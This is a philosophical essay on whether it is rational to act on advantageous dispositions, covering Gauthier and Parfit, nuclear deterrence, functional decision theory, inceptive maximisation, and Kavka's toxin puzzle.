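*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation. If only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other, that one cooperates and the other defects. This can matter in either direction. Suppose each independently recognises a fellow constrained maximiser 80% of the time and mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one 25% of the time. Both recognise each other in 64% of their meetings, so p/q is 0.64/0.25 = 2.56, below the threshold of 3.

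But in another 32% of their meetings, exactly one of them cooperates. The defector gets 1 and the cooperator 0, an average of 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 that Gauthier's model gives them for these meetings. When we correct for this, the constrained maximiser can expect 0.425 and the straightforward maximiser about 0.417, so constrained maximisation is slightly better after all. If mutual defection gave each of them more than 1/2, the correction would lower what the constrained maximiser can expect.

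Franssen also argues, as a more serious problem, that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single rational agent joining a population that simply follows rules. The formula treats r as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. With the payoffs above and p/q at 4, constrained maximisation is the better choice only if more than a third of the population already practises it. A group that starts above a third has reason to move towards universal cooperation, and one that starts below it towards universal defection. If they all choose at once, none of them can use the formula to decide until they know what the rest will choose.

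The formula shows only that constrained maximisation is the best disposition for some people in some populations. That is all Gauthier needs to raise the dispute with Parfit, which is about whether someone with good reason to be a constrained maximiser is rational to cooperate when defecting would benefit her more.

### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit tests Gauthier's principle on threats, where it looks less attractive than for promises. In his case Your Fatal Threat, two transparent people share a desert island. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out his threats even when this harms him too. He uses the bomb to make the other his slave. The slave can escape only by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who refuses to give in whatever the consequences. A threat-fulfiller who can see this has no reason to threaten the slave, since the threat would fail and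 the threat-fulfiller would have to blow himself up.

The slave becomes a threat-ignorer, which is a sensible gamble. Then, by bad luck, the man with the bomb has a momentary lapse, demands a coconut, and threatens to blow them both up if he doesn't get it. The slave knows that the man means it. Should he hand over the coconut?

Gauthier originally held a principle, which Parfit labels (A), that it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that doing so would make our lives go better. The threat-ignorer acquired his disposition for this reason, so (A) implies that it is rational for him to refuse and die over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted this implication, and wrote "We are unmoved" in reply to Parfit's objection in *Morals by Agreement*.

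He later retreated to (B), the view that it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it did make our lives go better. Having once expected it to do so is no longer enough. When the man with the bomb makes his threat, the threat-ignorer learns that acquiring his disposition has turned out badly, so (B) doesn't support ignoring the threat.

Parfit then supposes that the threat-ignorer would have died some time ago if he hadn't changed, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. Acquiring the disposition has now made his life go better on the whole, even if it kills him today. So (B) implies that it is rational for him to let the bomb go off. To rule out the idea that death might be better than slavery, Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the threat-ignorer will soon be free if he gives up the coconut.

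One might reply that he should have chosen a more sensible disposition, such as ignoring threats except when this would be disastrous. But the man with the bomb could then make disastrous threats. Gauthier himself says that any such exception may reduce the value of the disposition when one acquires it. Parfit adds that allowing exceptions here would mean allowing them for promises too, and someone who breaks promises when keeping them would be against his interests isn't very trustworthy.

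Once the rescuers are on the beach, the threat-ignorer has reason to get rid of his disposition if he can. Parfit thinks Gauthier has to accept this, and that it would then be very odd to say that acting on the disposition is still rational. A disposition too strong to overcome might excuse him for refusing, but it wouldn't make refusing a good decision.

This leads to (C), the view that it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now. Being a threat-ignorer has become disastrous, so (C) does not support the refusal in any version of the story. (C) also fits Gauthier's claim about Schelling's Case that the father acts rationally while drugged, because being mad is then the best state for him to be in.

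However, (C) no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people when they are making agreements, but often doesn't help them when the time comes to keep them. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a man had to be trustworthy in the desert to get his lift. In town, he would do better to be a straightforward maximiser just long enough to leave and keep his $1,000.

| Is it rational to act on the disposition? | Coconut, when the change has turned out badly | Coconut, when the change once saved his life | Paying the driver in town |
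|---|---|---|---|
| (A) It seemed worth acquiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (B) It was worth acquiring | No | Yes | Yes |
| (C) It is worth having now | No | No | No |

Gauthier wants "no" in both coconut cases and "yes" for the driver, but none of the three principles yields all three answers. He could defend (C) by pointing out that people are often negotiating a new agreement while they carry out an old one, so they still benefit from being trustworthy. Parfit accepts this for some promises, but people can break others quickly and in secret. Gauthier needed a new theory for those, since everyone already agrees that it is rational to keep a promise when breaking it would lose valuable business.

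### The dispute over nuclear retaliation

Gauthier's other main argument starts from intentions. Suppose a country will suffer a loss of 100 if an enemy attacks it, and that retaliating would add 10 to the loss and achieve nothing. The chance of an attack is 50% if the country has no intention of retaliating and 5% if it sincerely intends to. Its expected loss is 50 without the intention and 0.05 × 110 = 5.5 with it, so forming the intention seems clearly rational. But if the attack comes anyway, would it be rational to retaliate?

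Gauthier holds that retaliating is rational because it was rational to form the intention to retaliate. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, disagrees. He accepts Gauthier's view that the problem arises only when bluffing is useless, automatic retaliation is unavailable, and retaliating would serve no further purpose, such as protecting the country's reputation. But Lewis thinks that in such a case it is right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out.

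Gauthier called this inconsistent, since anyone who accepts a deterrent policy has to accept the actions it requires. Lewis replied that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are separate acts, and that he judges each on its merits. Even if the first causes the second, they need not be equally good ideas.

This is the same combination of verdicts that Parfit reaches about the drugged father, and it is consistent. It also seems right about the losses, because once the attack has come, the country can lose 100 or 110, and the earlier benefits of the policy are the same either way. Gauthier writes that a failed deterrer has a reason to go ahead because the expected utility of her policy depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit responds, "So what?" Her prospects once depended on that willingness, but this doesn't explain why she should act on it now.

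One might defend Gauthier by appealing to what an intention is. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, writes that forming an intention commits a person in certain ways, including to action, although people can change their minds and give their intentions up. If the deterrer has already committed herself, perhaps she needs no further justification for retaliating. This is plausible for ordinary plans. A woman who has decided to repaint her kitchen doesn't have to justify the project again each time she picks up the brush. But she would reconsider if she learned that the paint was poisonous, and a failed threat is more like that case. The deterrer formed her intention in order to prevent an attack, and she now knows that it didn't prevent one.

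Lewis himself gives a better argument for Gauthier's view in a footnote. To form an intention to retaliate, the deterrer has to do more than say "I shall". She has to give herself something that will move her to retaliate when the time comes, presumably a desire. If she has that desire, retaliating satisfies it, and is rational for the same reason that any act is rational when it gets the agent what she wants.

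Lewis answers that this makes the act rational only in a minimal sense. If the implanted desire doesn't fit with the rest of what she wants, satisfying it doesn't serve her desires taken as a whole. A man who hypnotised himself into wanting to smash his piano would satisfy that desire by smashing it, but frustrate most of his other desires about the piano.

### Are the acts only side-effects?

Parfit's point about the father, that his mad acts are only side-effects of a good policy, also applies to deterrence. The country's intention to retaliate protects it. If deterrence succeeds, the retaliation never happens, so it can't be necessary for success. Parfit admits that someone who adopts a useful disposition accepts, in a sense, that the resulting acts should happen. But this means only that things should be arranged so that the acts will happen, not that each act is a good choice when the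 agent comes to make it.

Gauthier holds that an act can be rational because it came from an advantageous state of mind, however badly it serves the agent. Parfit points out that even Hume, who set very few limits on what a person could rationally want, required people to try to achieve their aims. Gauthier's principle would allow an act to be rational even if the agent did it to frustrate his own aims. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, as do most readers of his examples of burnt manuscripts and beaten children.

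Gauthier's best reply is to give up such examples and return to the farmer. A patient who takes a medicine that makes her vomit doesn't have to decide to vomit, but the farmer will have to decide, in two weeks, to help his neighbour. His assurance is sincere only if he now expects to make that decision. If he agreed with Parfit that helping would be irrational, he would expect to decide against it, and he could no longer give the assurance. Helping may be a burden, but he can't treat it as a mere side-effect and still get the benefit.

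This reply is strong for agents who keep their ability to reason, such as the farmer and the hitchhiker. It doesn't work for the father, because the drug makes him act without his having to judge his acts sensible. Parfit accepts that people may need drugs or hypnosis to become disposed to act in ways they think irrational, and that believing the acts to be rational might be easier. But he thinks this shows only that the belief would be useful. The farmer may have no sufficient reason to help, in which case a fully rational farmer who knows this can't give the assurance and will harvest alone. Gauthier has to say that a theory with this result is mistaken about reasons, whereas Parfit can accept the result as the farmer's bad luck.

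Even if the reply succeeds for promises, it may prove too much. The deterrer also has to expect that she will carry out her plan, so the same argument would make it rational to retaliate. According to Macintosh, the theory Gauthier published in 1984 made both assurances and threats rational, while his 1994 theory does this only for assurances.

The test in the later theory is whether an agent who carries out her plan does better than if she had never adopted it. The farmer passes, because he ends up with 6 if he honours his assurance and would have had 0 without it. The hitchhiker also passes, since he is alive and $1,000 poorer instead of dead in the desert. The deterrer fails, because she loses 110 if she retaliates and would have lost at most 100 without the threat. The threat-ignorer also fails when he learns that his change has turned out badly, because if he refuses, he dies over a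 coconut.

This comes much closer to the verdicts Gauthier wanted, but a leader who knows that it would be irrational to retaliate can't sincerely intend to, at least by Gauthier's own argument about assurances. Her country again faces an expected loss of 50 instead of 5.5. Gauthier had objected to straightforward maximisation because it prevents people from making useful commitments, and his new theory prevents this one. He concedes in *Assure and Threaten* that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will always make an agent's life go as well as possible, because the agent has to deliberate at different times.

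Macintosh argues that neither of Gauthier's theories achieves what Gauthier wanted, and that both endorse the same actions as ordinary maximisation. He thinks that a theory could pass Gauthier's test only if it counted both assurances and threats as rational, and that it could do this only by requiring agents to change their aims first. The farmer would come to want to help his neighbour for its own sake, and the deterrer would come to want revenge. Each could then carry out the plan as a straightforward maximiser and would no longer need Gauthier's principle to justify it.

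## The view that a rational decision procedure is one that succeeds

Parfit and Gauthier both start with an agent who would do better if it were disposed to choose differently. They disagree about whether its acts are rational once its disposition has changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the agent shouldn't have to change its disposition first. If choosing differently would make it better off, it should choose differently, and a theory on which this is irrational is a bad theory of rationality.

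Yudkowsky's post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* argues for this view using a dialogue by the philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT. In a version of Newcomb's problem, Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and gets nothing else, while Irene refuses it and gets the million. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were like her. Rachel admits that she does, because the predictor would then have left her the million. But she explains that she is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of Irene's choice, and that she should take the $1,000 whatever type of person she is.

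Yudkowsky doesn't think Rachel can claim to be more rational than Irene and also envy her. If the predictor rewarded people for having a certain gene, it would make sense to envy them the gene. But this predictor pays anyone who will take one box, however they arrive at that choice. Irene's only advantage is her choice, which Rachel could also have made. He thinks part of what "rational" means is never envying another person's mere choices.

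He also asks whether someone in Rachel's position would spend an extra hour looking for a proof that taking one box is reasonable. If she found a proof, she would take one box and find it full. People normally reason to discover which choice is best, so it would be odd for them to need an argument for a choice they already wish they could make.

Yudkowsky concedes that this doesn't refute CDT. To replace CDT, he needs a rule that recommends taking one box and doesn't give bad advice in other cases. EDT gives bad advice when it recommends giving up harmless smoking. He and Nate Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT) as a rule that meets both requirements.

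### How functional decision theory works

An agent who follows FDT chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the idea with a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason in exactly the same way and can't communicate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

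Under CDT, each twin reasons that her choice can't affect the other's and that defecting always brings an extra $1,000, so both defect and end up with $1,000. Under FDT, each notices that her twin is reasoning the same way and will reach the same conclusion. She therefore compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

The twins are connected like two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be silly to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other still shows 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence", and it holds between any two systems that compute the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink.

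In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, which works like a second calculator. The agent's reasoning then has three steps:

1. If her procedure's output is "one box", she takes one box, and there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled it. This is worth $990,000.
2. If the output is "both boxes", there is only a 1% chance that the opaque box is full. This is worth $11,000.
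3. The first output is better, so she takes one box.

These sums are the same as EDT's, but for a different reason, as the smoking gene case shows. The gene doesn't contain a model of the smoker or compute her decision, so her chance of cancer is the same whichever output she considers, and FDT recommends smoking.

One can write the three theories in nearly the same form. Each recommends the act *a* for which the expected value V is highest, but they calculate the expectation differently:

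- EDT: E(V | act = *a*)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = *a*))
- FDT: E(V | do(output = *a*))

EDT treats the act as evidence. The "do" in the other two formulas comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and means setting one variable, updating everything that depends on it, and leaving the rest unchanged. Under CDT the agent sets her physical act, which leaves the forecast as it was, while under FDT she sets the output of her decision procedure, which changes both the act and the forecast.

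Once the agent has worked out that she will take one box, she can be 99% sure that it is full. She still has reason not to switch to taking both, because to imagine taking both, she has to imagine her procedure giving a different output, and in that case the box would probably be empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the dominance argument in the same way. Two-boxing is $1,000 better only if one varies the act while holding the forecast fixed. They think doing so is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while the sum of the two numbers entered is still 7336. A defender of CDT will reply that the contents of the boxes, unlike the sum, are fixed whatever the agent does. The dominance argument doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what to hold fixed.

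### Paying the driver

In Parfit's hitchhiker, FDT differs from both older theories. A man dying in the desert gets a lift only if the driver expects him to pay her $1,000 in town. Dying is worth $0 to him, and getting to town is worth $1,000,000.

Followers of CDT and EDT would both keep the money. The driver predicts this with 99% accuracy, so each has a 1% chance of a lift. That chance is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

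A follower of FDT asks what his procedure should output when he is in town and the driver wants her money. In the desert, the driver was trying to predict this output. He pays, because the output "pay" gives him a 99% chance of a lift, worth 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010, whereas "keep the money" has an expected value of only $10,000.

He does this calculation in town, even though he already knows by then that he has survived. Under CDT and EDT, he would take his survival as given whichever act he was considering. Under FDT, he uses the fact that he is in town to identify which output he is choosing, namely his response to being in town, but he doesn't assume that he would still be there if that output were different.

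Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker case is equivalent to a Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in one box only if she expects the agent to see it and still leave the $1,000 in the other. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, even though the agent can see the million. Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these people may be reacting to betraying someone who saved their life. If so, the hitchhiker case is weaker evidence for FDT than it seems, because paying may strike us as decent rather than rational.

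FDT also isn't a rule to keep one's promises, because under FDT the man pays only if the driver is good enough at predicting him. If she decided by tossing a coin, paying would be worth 0.5 × $999,000 = $499,500 and not paying 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, so he would keep his money. With these amounts, she needs to be only slightly better than a coin for him to pay.

### Why this agent doesn't need to change itself

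Suppose someone in the desert sells pills that make people pay their debts. A pill raises the value of a CDT follower's prospects from $10,000 to $989,010, so it is worth $979,010 to him. An FDT follower already has prospects worth $989,010, so the pill is worth nothing to him, and he would refuse it if it gave him a headache.

This holds for choice-based penalties in general. If a penaliser responds only to what an agent will choose, a commitment protects the agent by changing the choice the penaliser foresees. A follower of FDT already takes this into account when comparing outputs, so it chooses as it would have committed itself to choose. It also needs no warning, because it can work out what to do when it is already in town, whereas a follower of CDT has to get the pill before meeting the driver.

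The same reasoning applies to threats. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer whose program will publish a secret, costing both her and her victim $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT would pay, so she blackmails them. A follower of FDT would refuse, so she leaves him alone if she predicts perfectly.

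If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, a follower of FDT compares the average cost of refusing with the cost of paying. Suppose she wrongly predicts that 0.09% of refusers will pay, and so threatens them. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while people who would pay always lose $1,000, so he refuses. If her error rate is above 0.1%, he pays. Parfit's threat-ignorer had to make himself ignore threats and then couldn't stop, but a follower of FDT refuses only when he expects to lose less by refusing.

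All this assumes that the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. If the driver judges strangers by their shoes because people with polished shoes usually pay, her forecast doesn't depend on what the man would decide in town. He should polish his shoes and keep the money. So a follower of FDT may still have reason to change something about himself, but not how he makes decisions.

### Fair problems

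Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, and they say they have found no exception. They don't claim that it does best in every possible situation, and they assume that the agent has accurate beliefs about its situation.

They explain why they need this restriction by imagining alphabetical decision theory, the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A doctor who followed it would amputate a leg rather than bandage it. Yet he would do very well if a reliable predictor rewarded followers of this rule and punished everyone else. A defender of CDT could say that Newcomb's problem is similar, since it happens to reward followers of EDT and FDT.

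Yudkowsky and Soares give two replies. The first is that we can dismiss the doctor's success because we already know his rule gives terrible advice in most situations. Dismissing FDT's success in the same way would require first showing that FDT is a bad theory, which is the point in dispute. The second is that the alphabetical predictor rewards people for the rule they use, so another doctor who amputated the leg because it was gangrenous would get nothing. Newcomb's predictor pays everyone who predictably takes one box, whatever rule they use.

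The second reply is better because it identifies a real difference between the cases. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a problem with the definition of fairness. A game could punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular follower of FDT. The game seems fair, because the payoffs depend only on what players do. Yet that follower of FDT always loses, while a follower of CDT might win.

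They think one should instead compare her result with that of a CDT follower who has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general. Until someone does, the claim that FDT wins every fair problem is hard to test, because FDT's defenders could call a problem unfair whenever FDT loses it.

### Following the plan that was best at the beginning

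Preston Greene reaches similar conclusions in his 2013 dissertation without using subjunctive dependence. He starts by asking what it means for an agent to be transparent. Parfit has the driver detect what the hitchhiker believes he will do. Gauthier has people detect each other's dispositions. In a case by John Broome, a wolf detects a shepherd's intentions and will let the flock pass only if the shepherd intends to hand over his best lamb afterwards.

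Greene objects to all three descriptions because a belief, disposition or intention matters to the driver only as a sign of what the hitchhiker will do. She doesn't care what he believes in the desert if she expects him to change his mind in town. Greene therefore defines transparency as being reliably predictable. For example, an agent might have a 90% chance of being helped if he would pay and a 10% chance if he wouldn't. Under this definition, all three stories have the same structure as Newcomb's problem with the boxes open.

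Greene discusses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers $1,000,000 to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. They don't have to drink it to get the money. Gauthier would say that nobody can form this intention while expecting to drop it. Greene regards that as a question about intentions and sees no special problem for straightforward maximisers. If they can choose to have the intention, they should have it at midnight and drop it afterwards. They do worse than others only if the billionaire instead pays people he predicts will drink.

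Greene also argues that such situations are common. Suppose a runner can't face her usual four laps, so she makes a deal with herself to run only three. She will go out only if she believes that she will stop after three. But she knows that by then she will probably think a fourth lap is worth running. She therefore expects to run four, and stays at home.

His solution is inceptive maximisation. An agent who follows it performs an act if that act belongs to the plan with the highest expected utility at the beginning, before anyone has made a prediction. Before the driver reads him, the hitchhiker would do best to plan to pay, so he should pay when he gets to town. Even if he never made this plan in the desert, he needs only to work out which plan would have been best, using what he now knows. If he learns in town that the driver was guessing, he can keep the money.

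Greene evaluates plans from the beginning because an agent may face more than one prediction, and a later standpoint leaves out those already made. Suppose one psychologist gives someone $1,000,000,000 if she predicts that he will accept $1,000 next week. A day later, a second psychologist gives him $1,000,000 if he predicts that he will refuse the $1,000. Both are right 90% of the time. After the first prediction but before the second, the best plan is to refuse. Before both predictions, however, a plan to accept is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or about $900 million, while a plan to refuse is worth about $101 million.

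It is less clear when "the beginning" is. If it is the beginning of the agent's life, a prediction made a minute after his birth affects what he should do but one made a minute before doesn't. Greene finds this arbitrary and suggests going back to the beginning of everything. The agent would then have to give up $1,000 today because of a forecast made before he existed.

### Does a theory's success carry over?

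Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares evaluating a decision theory to testing a drug. A researcher has to decide what to vary. In Newcomb's problem, if she holds the contents of the boxes fixed and varies only the act, people who take both boxes always get $1,000 more. If she instead varies people's decision theory before the prediction, those whose theory recommends taking one box usually end up much richer. Greene thinks people who disagree about the problem often have different experiments in mind.

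He prefers to vary the theory. Once we control for agents' abilities, luck and mistaken beliefs, he finds it odd to treat rationality as a further handicap. A theory also has to do well in more than one problem. EDT does well in the standard Newcomb problem, but not when the boxes are transparent.

Another case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows that EDT can do worse than CDT. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to her if either she has no termites and will respond by paying him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be excellent news about her house, so under EDT she pays, even though paying doesn't remove any termites.

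If the chance of termites is 10% and this predictor is never wrong, the average results are as follows:

| | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's hitchhiker | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $10,000 | −$100,000 |
| EDT | $990,000 | $10,000 | −$100,900 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $989,010 | −$100,000 |
| Inceptive maximisation | $990,000 | $989,010 | −$100,000 |

This is good evidence that an agent following a single rule can collect the million without paying for good news. It doesn't show that the same rule will do best in problems nobody has thought of yet. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable test.

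He also counts a test only if the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and the rewards don't depend on which decision theory they use. A prediction made before the agent's birth doesn't count either, because adopting a different theory couldn't have influenced it. This standard is narrower than the one his dissertation suggested, which went back to the beginning of everything.

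### What the view can offer the demon's victim

Chappell's demon fails Greene's test for a suitable problem and isn't fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. Like any other theory of choice, FDT can't protect the woman from torture. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory is safe when a mind reader punishes people for their decision procedure. Their only available defence of FDT is that the problem is unfair.

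Greene imagines a demon determined to hurt inceptive maximisers. If the demon punishes farmers who return their neighbours' help, or who he predicts would return it, inceptive maximisers will stop returning it, because the best plan now takes the punishment into account. He can hurt them only by punishing them for being inceptive maximisers. Greene compares this to killing people with red hair, which doesn't show that people with red hair make bad decisions.

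He adds that if inceptive maximisers knew about this demon and could become something else, their own theory would recommend doing so. By the same reasoning, the woman should take the pill on Thursday, as Parfit would also advise. So an agent who needs to become irrational doesn't always have the wrong theory of rationality, since she could start with the best theory and still need the pill.

### Chappell's objection

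Chappell introduced his demon to criticise Yudkowsky, who had proposed working out what is reasonable by looking at which agents end up rich. In a world with the demon, the people who do best can barely reason, so they would be poor models to learn from. This is a good objection to the slogan that rational agents should win. It doesn't refute the principle about envy, because that principle applies only when people do better because of their choices, and nobody escapes the demon by making a particular choice.

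Chappell also thinks the principle about envy confuses a disposition with a choice. On his reading, Rachel envies Irene's disposition, not her choice. She wishes she had been disposed to take one box when the predictor examined her, so that the million would be there. She would then like to surprise the predictor by taking both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

Defenders of this view reply that only choices matter here, and that Rachel can't count on this combination. If she is going to take both boxes at the last moment, an accurate predictor will foresee it. Out of a hundred people with the same plan, about 99 will find the opaque box empty. Rachel can reliably get the million without the extra $1,000, and to do so she only has to be someone who takes one box when the time comes.

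This shows that Rachel can't expect to carry out her plan, but Chappell can still ask what she should do if she faces a full box. Taking the $1,000 as well wouldn't make the million disappear. His distinction is most persuasive when the agent can see the contents, or is already in town. Followers of FDT have to say that an agent should give up $1,000 in these cases, even though doing so improves nothing that happens afterwards.

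### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT for a journal, criticised FDT's advice in cases like blackmail in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone who would refuse to pay is less likely to be threatened, but once a threat has arrived, refusing can be disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their agent would refuse even when he knows that the blackmailer has misjudged him, and would then lose $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Parfit's threat-ignorer dies for a similar reason if he refuses to give in to a threat over a coconut.

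In one of Schwarz's examples, a man is certain that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same decision and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist.

Suppose that a miserable life is worth 10 to him, a happy one 50 and not existing 0, and that he is 90% sure his father followed FDT. If FDT's output is "have children", he gets 10. If it is "don't", he has a 10% chance of existing and being happy, which is worth 5. So FDT recommends having children and being miserable. But the man already exists, and staying childless would not change that, so a follower of CDT in his position would stay childless and be happy.

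A defender of FDT could reply that this comparison leaves out the people who were never born. If the father had also followed CDT and disliked the idea of children as much, there would be no son to be happy. The same reasoning supports paying the driver, since one has to count the people who died in the desert. But it is much harder to accept here, because the man would be ruining his life to secure something that has already happened.

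FDT also needs an account of what would change if a decision procedure gave a different output. For a fixed procedure and input, a different output is as impossible as a different answer to 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such impossible suppositions. In their examples, they decide by hand which things depend on the agent's procedure. The dependence is clear for a perfect copy of the agent but much less clear for a father who reasoned roughly as his son does.

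Schwarz thinks changing what an agent wants can provide many of the benefits of FDT. Blackmailers would also avoid a vengeful follower of CDT, and a follower of CDT who cares about other people would pay the driver. Macintosh made a similar suggestion about Gauthier's farmer. Changing an agent's desires avoids impossible suppositions, but an agent who doesn't already have the right desires must acquire them in time, and may then have to keep them. A vengeful man might ruin himself to punish a blackmailer who threatens people at random, whereas a follower of FDT would pay the $1,000.

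## Whether an agent can change itself in order to escape the penalty

Chappell's demon doesn't care why his victim took the pill, and the robber in Schelling's Case doesn't care why the father took the drug. Other penalisers might care, and Phil Goetz described one in reply to Yudkowsky's slogan that rational agents should win. He called the case Augustine's paradox, after the prayer "Lord, make me chaste – but not yet!"

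### Augustine's paradox

As Goetz understands it, most kinds of Christianity teach that a person's eternal fate depends on their state at the moment of death. Someone who lives almost faultlessly but sins ten minutes before dying and doesn't repent goes to hell, while someone who sins all their life but repents in the final minute goes to heaven. Many Christians would dispute the first claim, but the puzzle depends only on the second.

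A selfish man who believes this might plan to do as he likes for decades and repent on his deathbed, but God condemns anyone who repents as part of a plan. The best life for him is therefore to be selfish without intending to repent, and then to repent sincerely at the last moment. Goetz doesn't think he can get this life by any rational means. Someone who has never thought about the matter may live this way by chance, but once a man has worked out that it is the best life, anything he does to bring it about is part of a plan.

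Goetz thinks an emotional man could win where the rational one loses, if he is afraid of hell and cares irrationally little about the future. Suppose he halves the weight he gives to an event for every hour until it happens. Hell would be a loss of 1,000,000 when it begins, and repenting means giving up pleasures worth 1,000. With t hours to live, he repents if 1,000,000 ÷ 2^t is more than 1,000, which first happens just under ten hours before he dies. Until then he doesn't worry about hell enough to change anything, so he never makes a plan.

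A rational person might try to adopt this way of discounting on purpose. Goetz considers a more lenient God, who allows any general strategy that is also useful outside this paradox, even if the person adopted it partly because of hell. The strategy would then work, but Goetz expects the person's life as a whole to go badly. With the figures above, the person would rather have $1 now than $16 million this time tomorrow. He would never save money or see a dentist, and would lose much of what he hoped to gain by being selfish.

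Goetz refuses to exclude his original God as unfair, because Yudkowsky himself had said that nature doesn't care whether problems are fair, and because billions of people have believed in a rather similar God. Like Chappell's demon, this God counts against the slogan but not against the later claim for FDT, which covers only fair problems.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) introduced a case that raises the same difficulty without God or hell. A billionaire offers a man $1,000,000 to intend to drink a toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day. A brain scanner checks at midnight whether he intends to drink it the next afternoon. If he has the intention, the money reaches his account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking, and he is free to change his mind.

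The man would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, but he doesn't have to be ill to get the money. By the afternoon it will either be in his account or not, and drinking won't change that, so he will have a strong reason not to drink and no reason to drink. He knows this at midnight, so he expects not to drink and therefore can't really intend to. Nor can he get around this by planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight, because someone with that plan intends at most to form an intention, not to drink.

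The man's son suggests that he hire a hitman to kill him if he doesn't drink the toxin, or sign a contract that gives all his money to his least favourite political party if he doesn't. Either would give him a real reason to drink. But the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, as well as using a hypnotist or forgetting the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, the man grits his teeth and mutters that he will drink the toxin.

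Kavka argues that the man fails because intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act. If they were instead commands that people give themselves, he would only have to give the command on time. The million is a reason to intend to drink, but not a reason to drink. Our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as our evidence limits what we can believe.

Kavka had reached a similar result about nuclear deterrence in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). An intention to retaliate can have "autonomous effects", such as preventing an attack, that don't depend on anyone carrying it out. A good and rational leader may therefore have every reason to form the intention but conclusive moral reasons never to act on it. Kavka thinks the leader's virtue prevents him from forming the intention, and that if he pledges to himself to retaliate, he is only trying to form it.

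Some philosophers think the man can win the money because drinking the toxin would be rational. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, examines two arguments for this. Gauthier argues that intending to drink and then drinking brings $1,000,000 and a day's pain, which is much better than doing neither. The other argument is that the man has promised himself to drink. Levy rejects both. The million made it rational to intend to drink, but drinking brings only pain. The promise was meant to make the man richer, which it has already done, so he harms nobody by breaking it.

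Levy seems right that drinking the toxin in the afternoon would be irrational. But a man who sincerely believed Gauthier's argument would expect to drink it, so he could intend to at midnight and win the million even if the argument is wrong.

The puzzle is less severe if the scanner makes mistakes. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, models the puzzle with an imperfect lie detector and cites estimates that real ones are right 70 to 80% of the time. At 75% accuracy, someone who truthfully says he intends to drink can expect $750,000, and someone who lies about it can expect $250,000. Wapner finds that the course of action his model yields is irrational, so it is no use to a rational player. Such a player could still tell the lie without changing himself.

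### Ways of changing oneself

The toxin puzzle shows that wanting a state of mind because it would be rewarded is often not enough to produce it. Other means might still work, which is why the billionaire's contract forbids hypnotists.

A drug or a hypnotist is the most direct method, because neither requires the agent to have a reason for the new attitude. Habit is slower and doesn't suit Augustine's paradox, because a man who practises repentance for years gives up the selfish life he wanted, while one who practises selfishness makes repentance harder. Mawson (2023), in *On the prudence of adopting a ‘Sin now; repent later’ policy*, compares the selfish man to someone who eats a whole chocolate cake because he is confident he will resist cake from next week.

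An agent can also acquire new preferences. Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from promises they make to themselves. Someone like that could promise himself that he would drink the toxin, and would then have a reason to drink it. The man in the puzzle doesn't have this pride, and he would have to acquire it by midnight.

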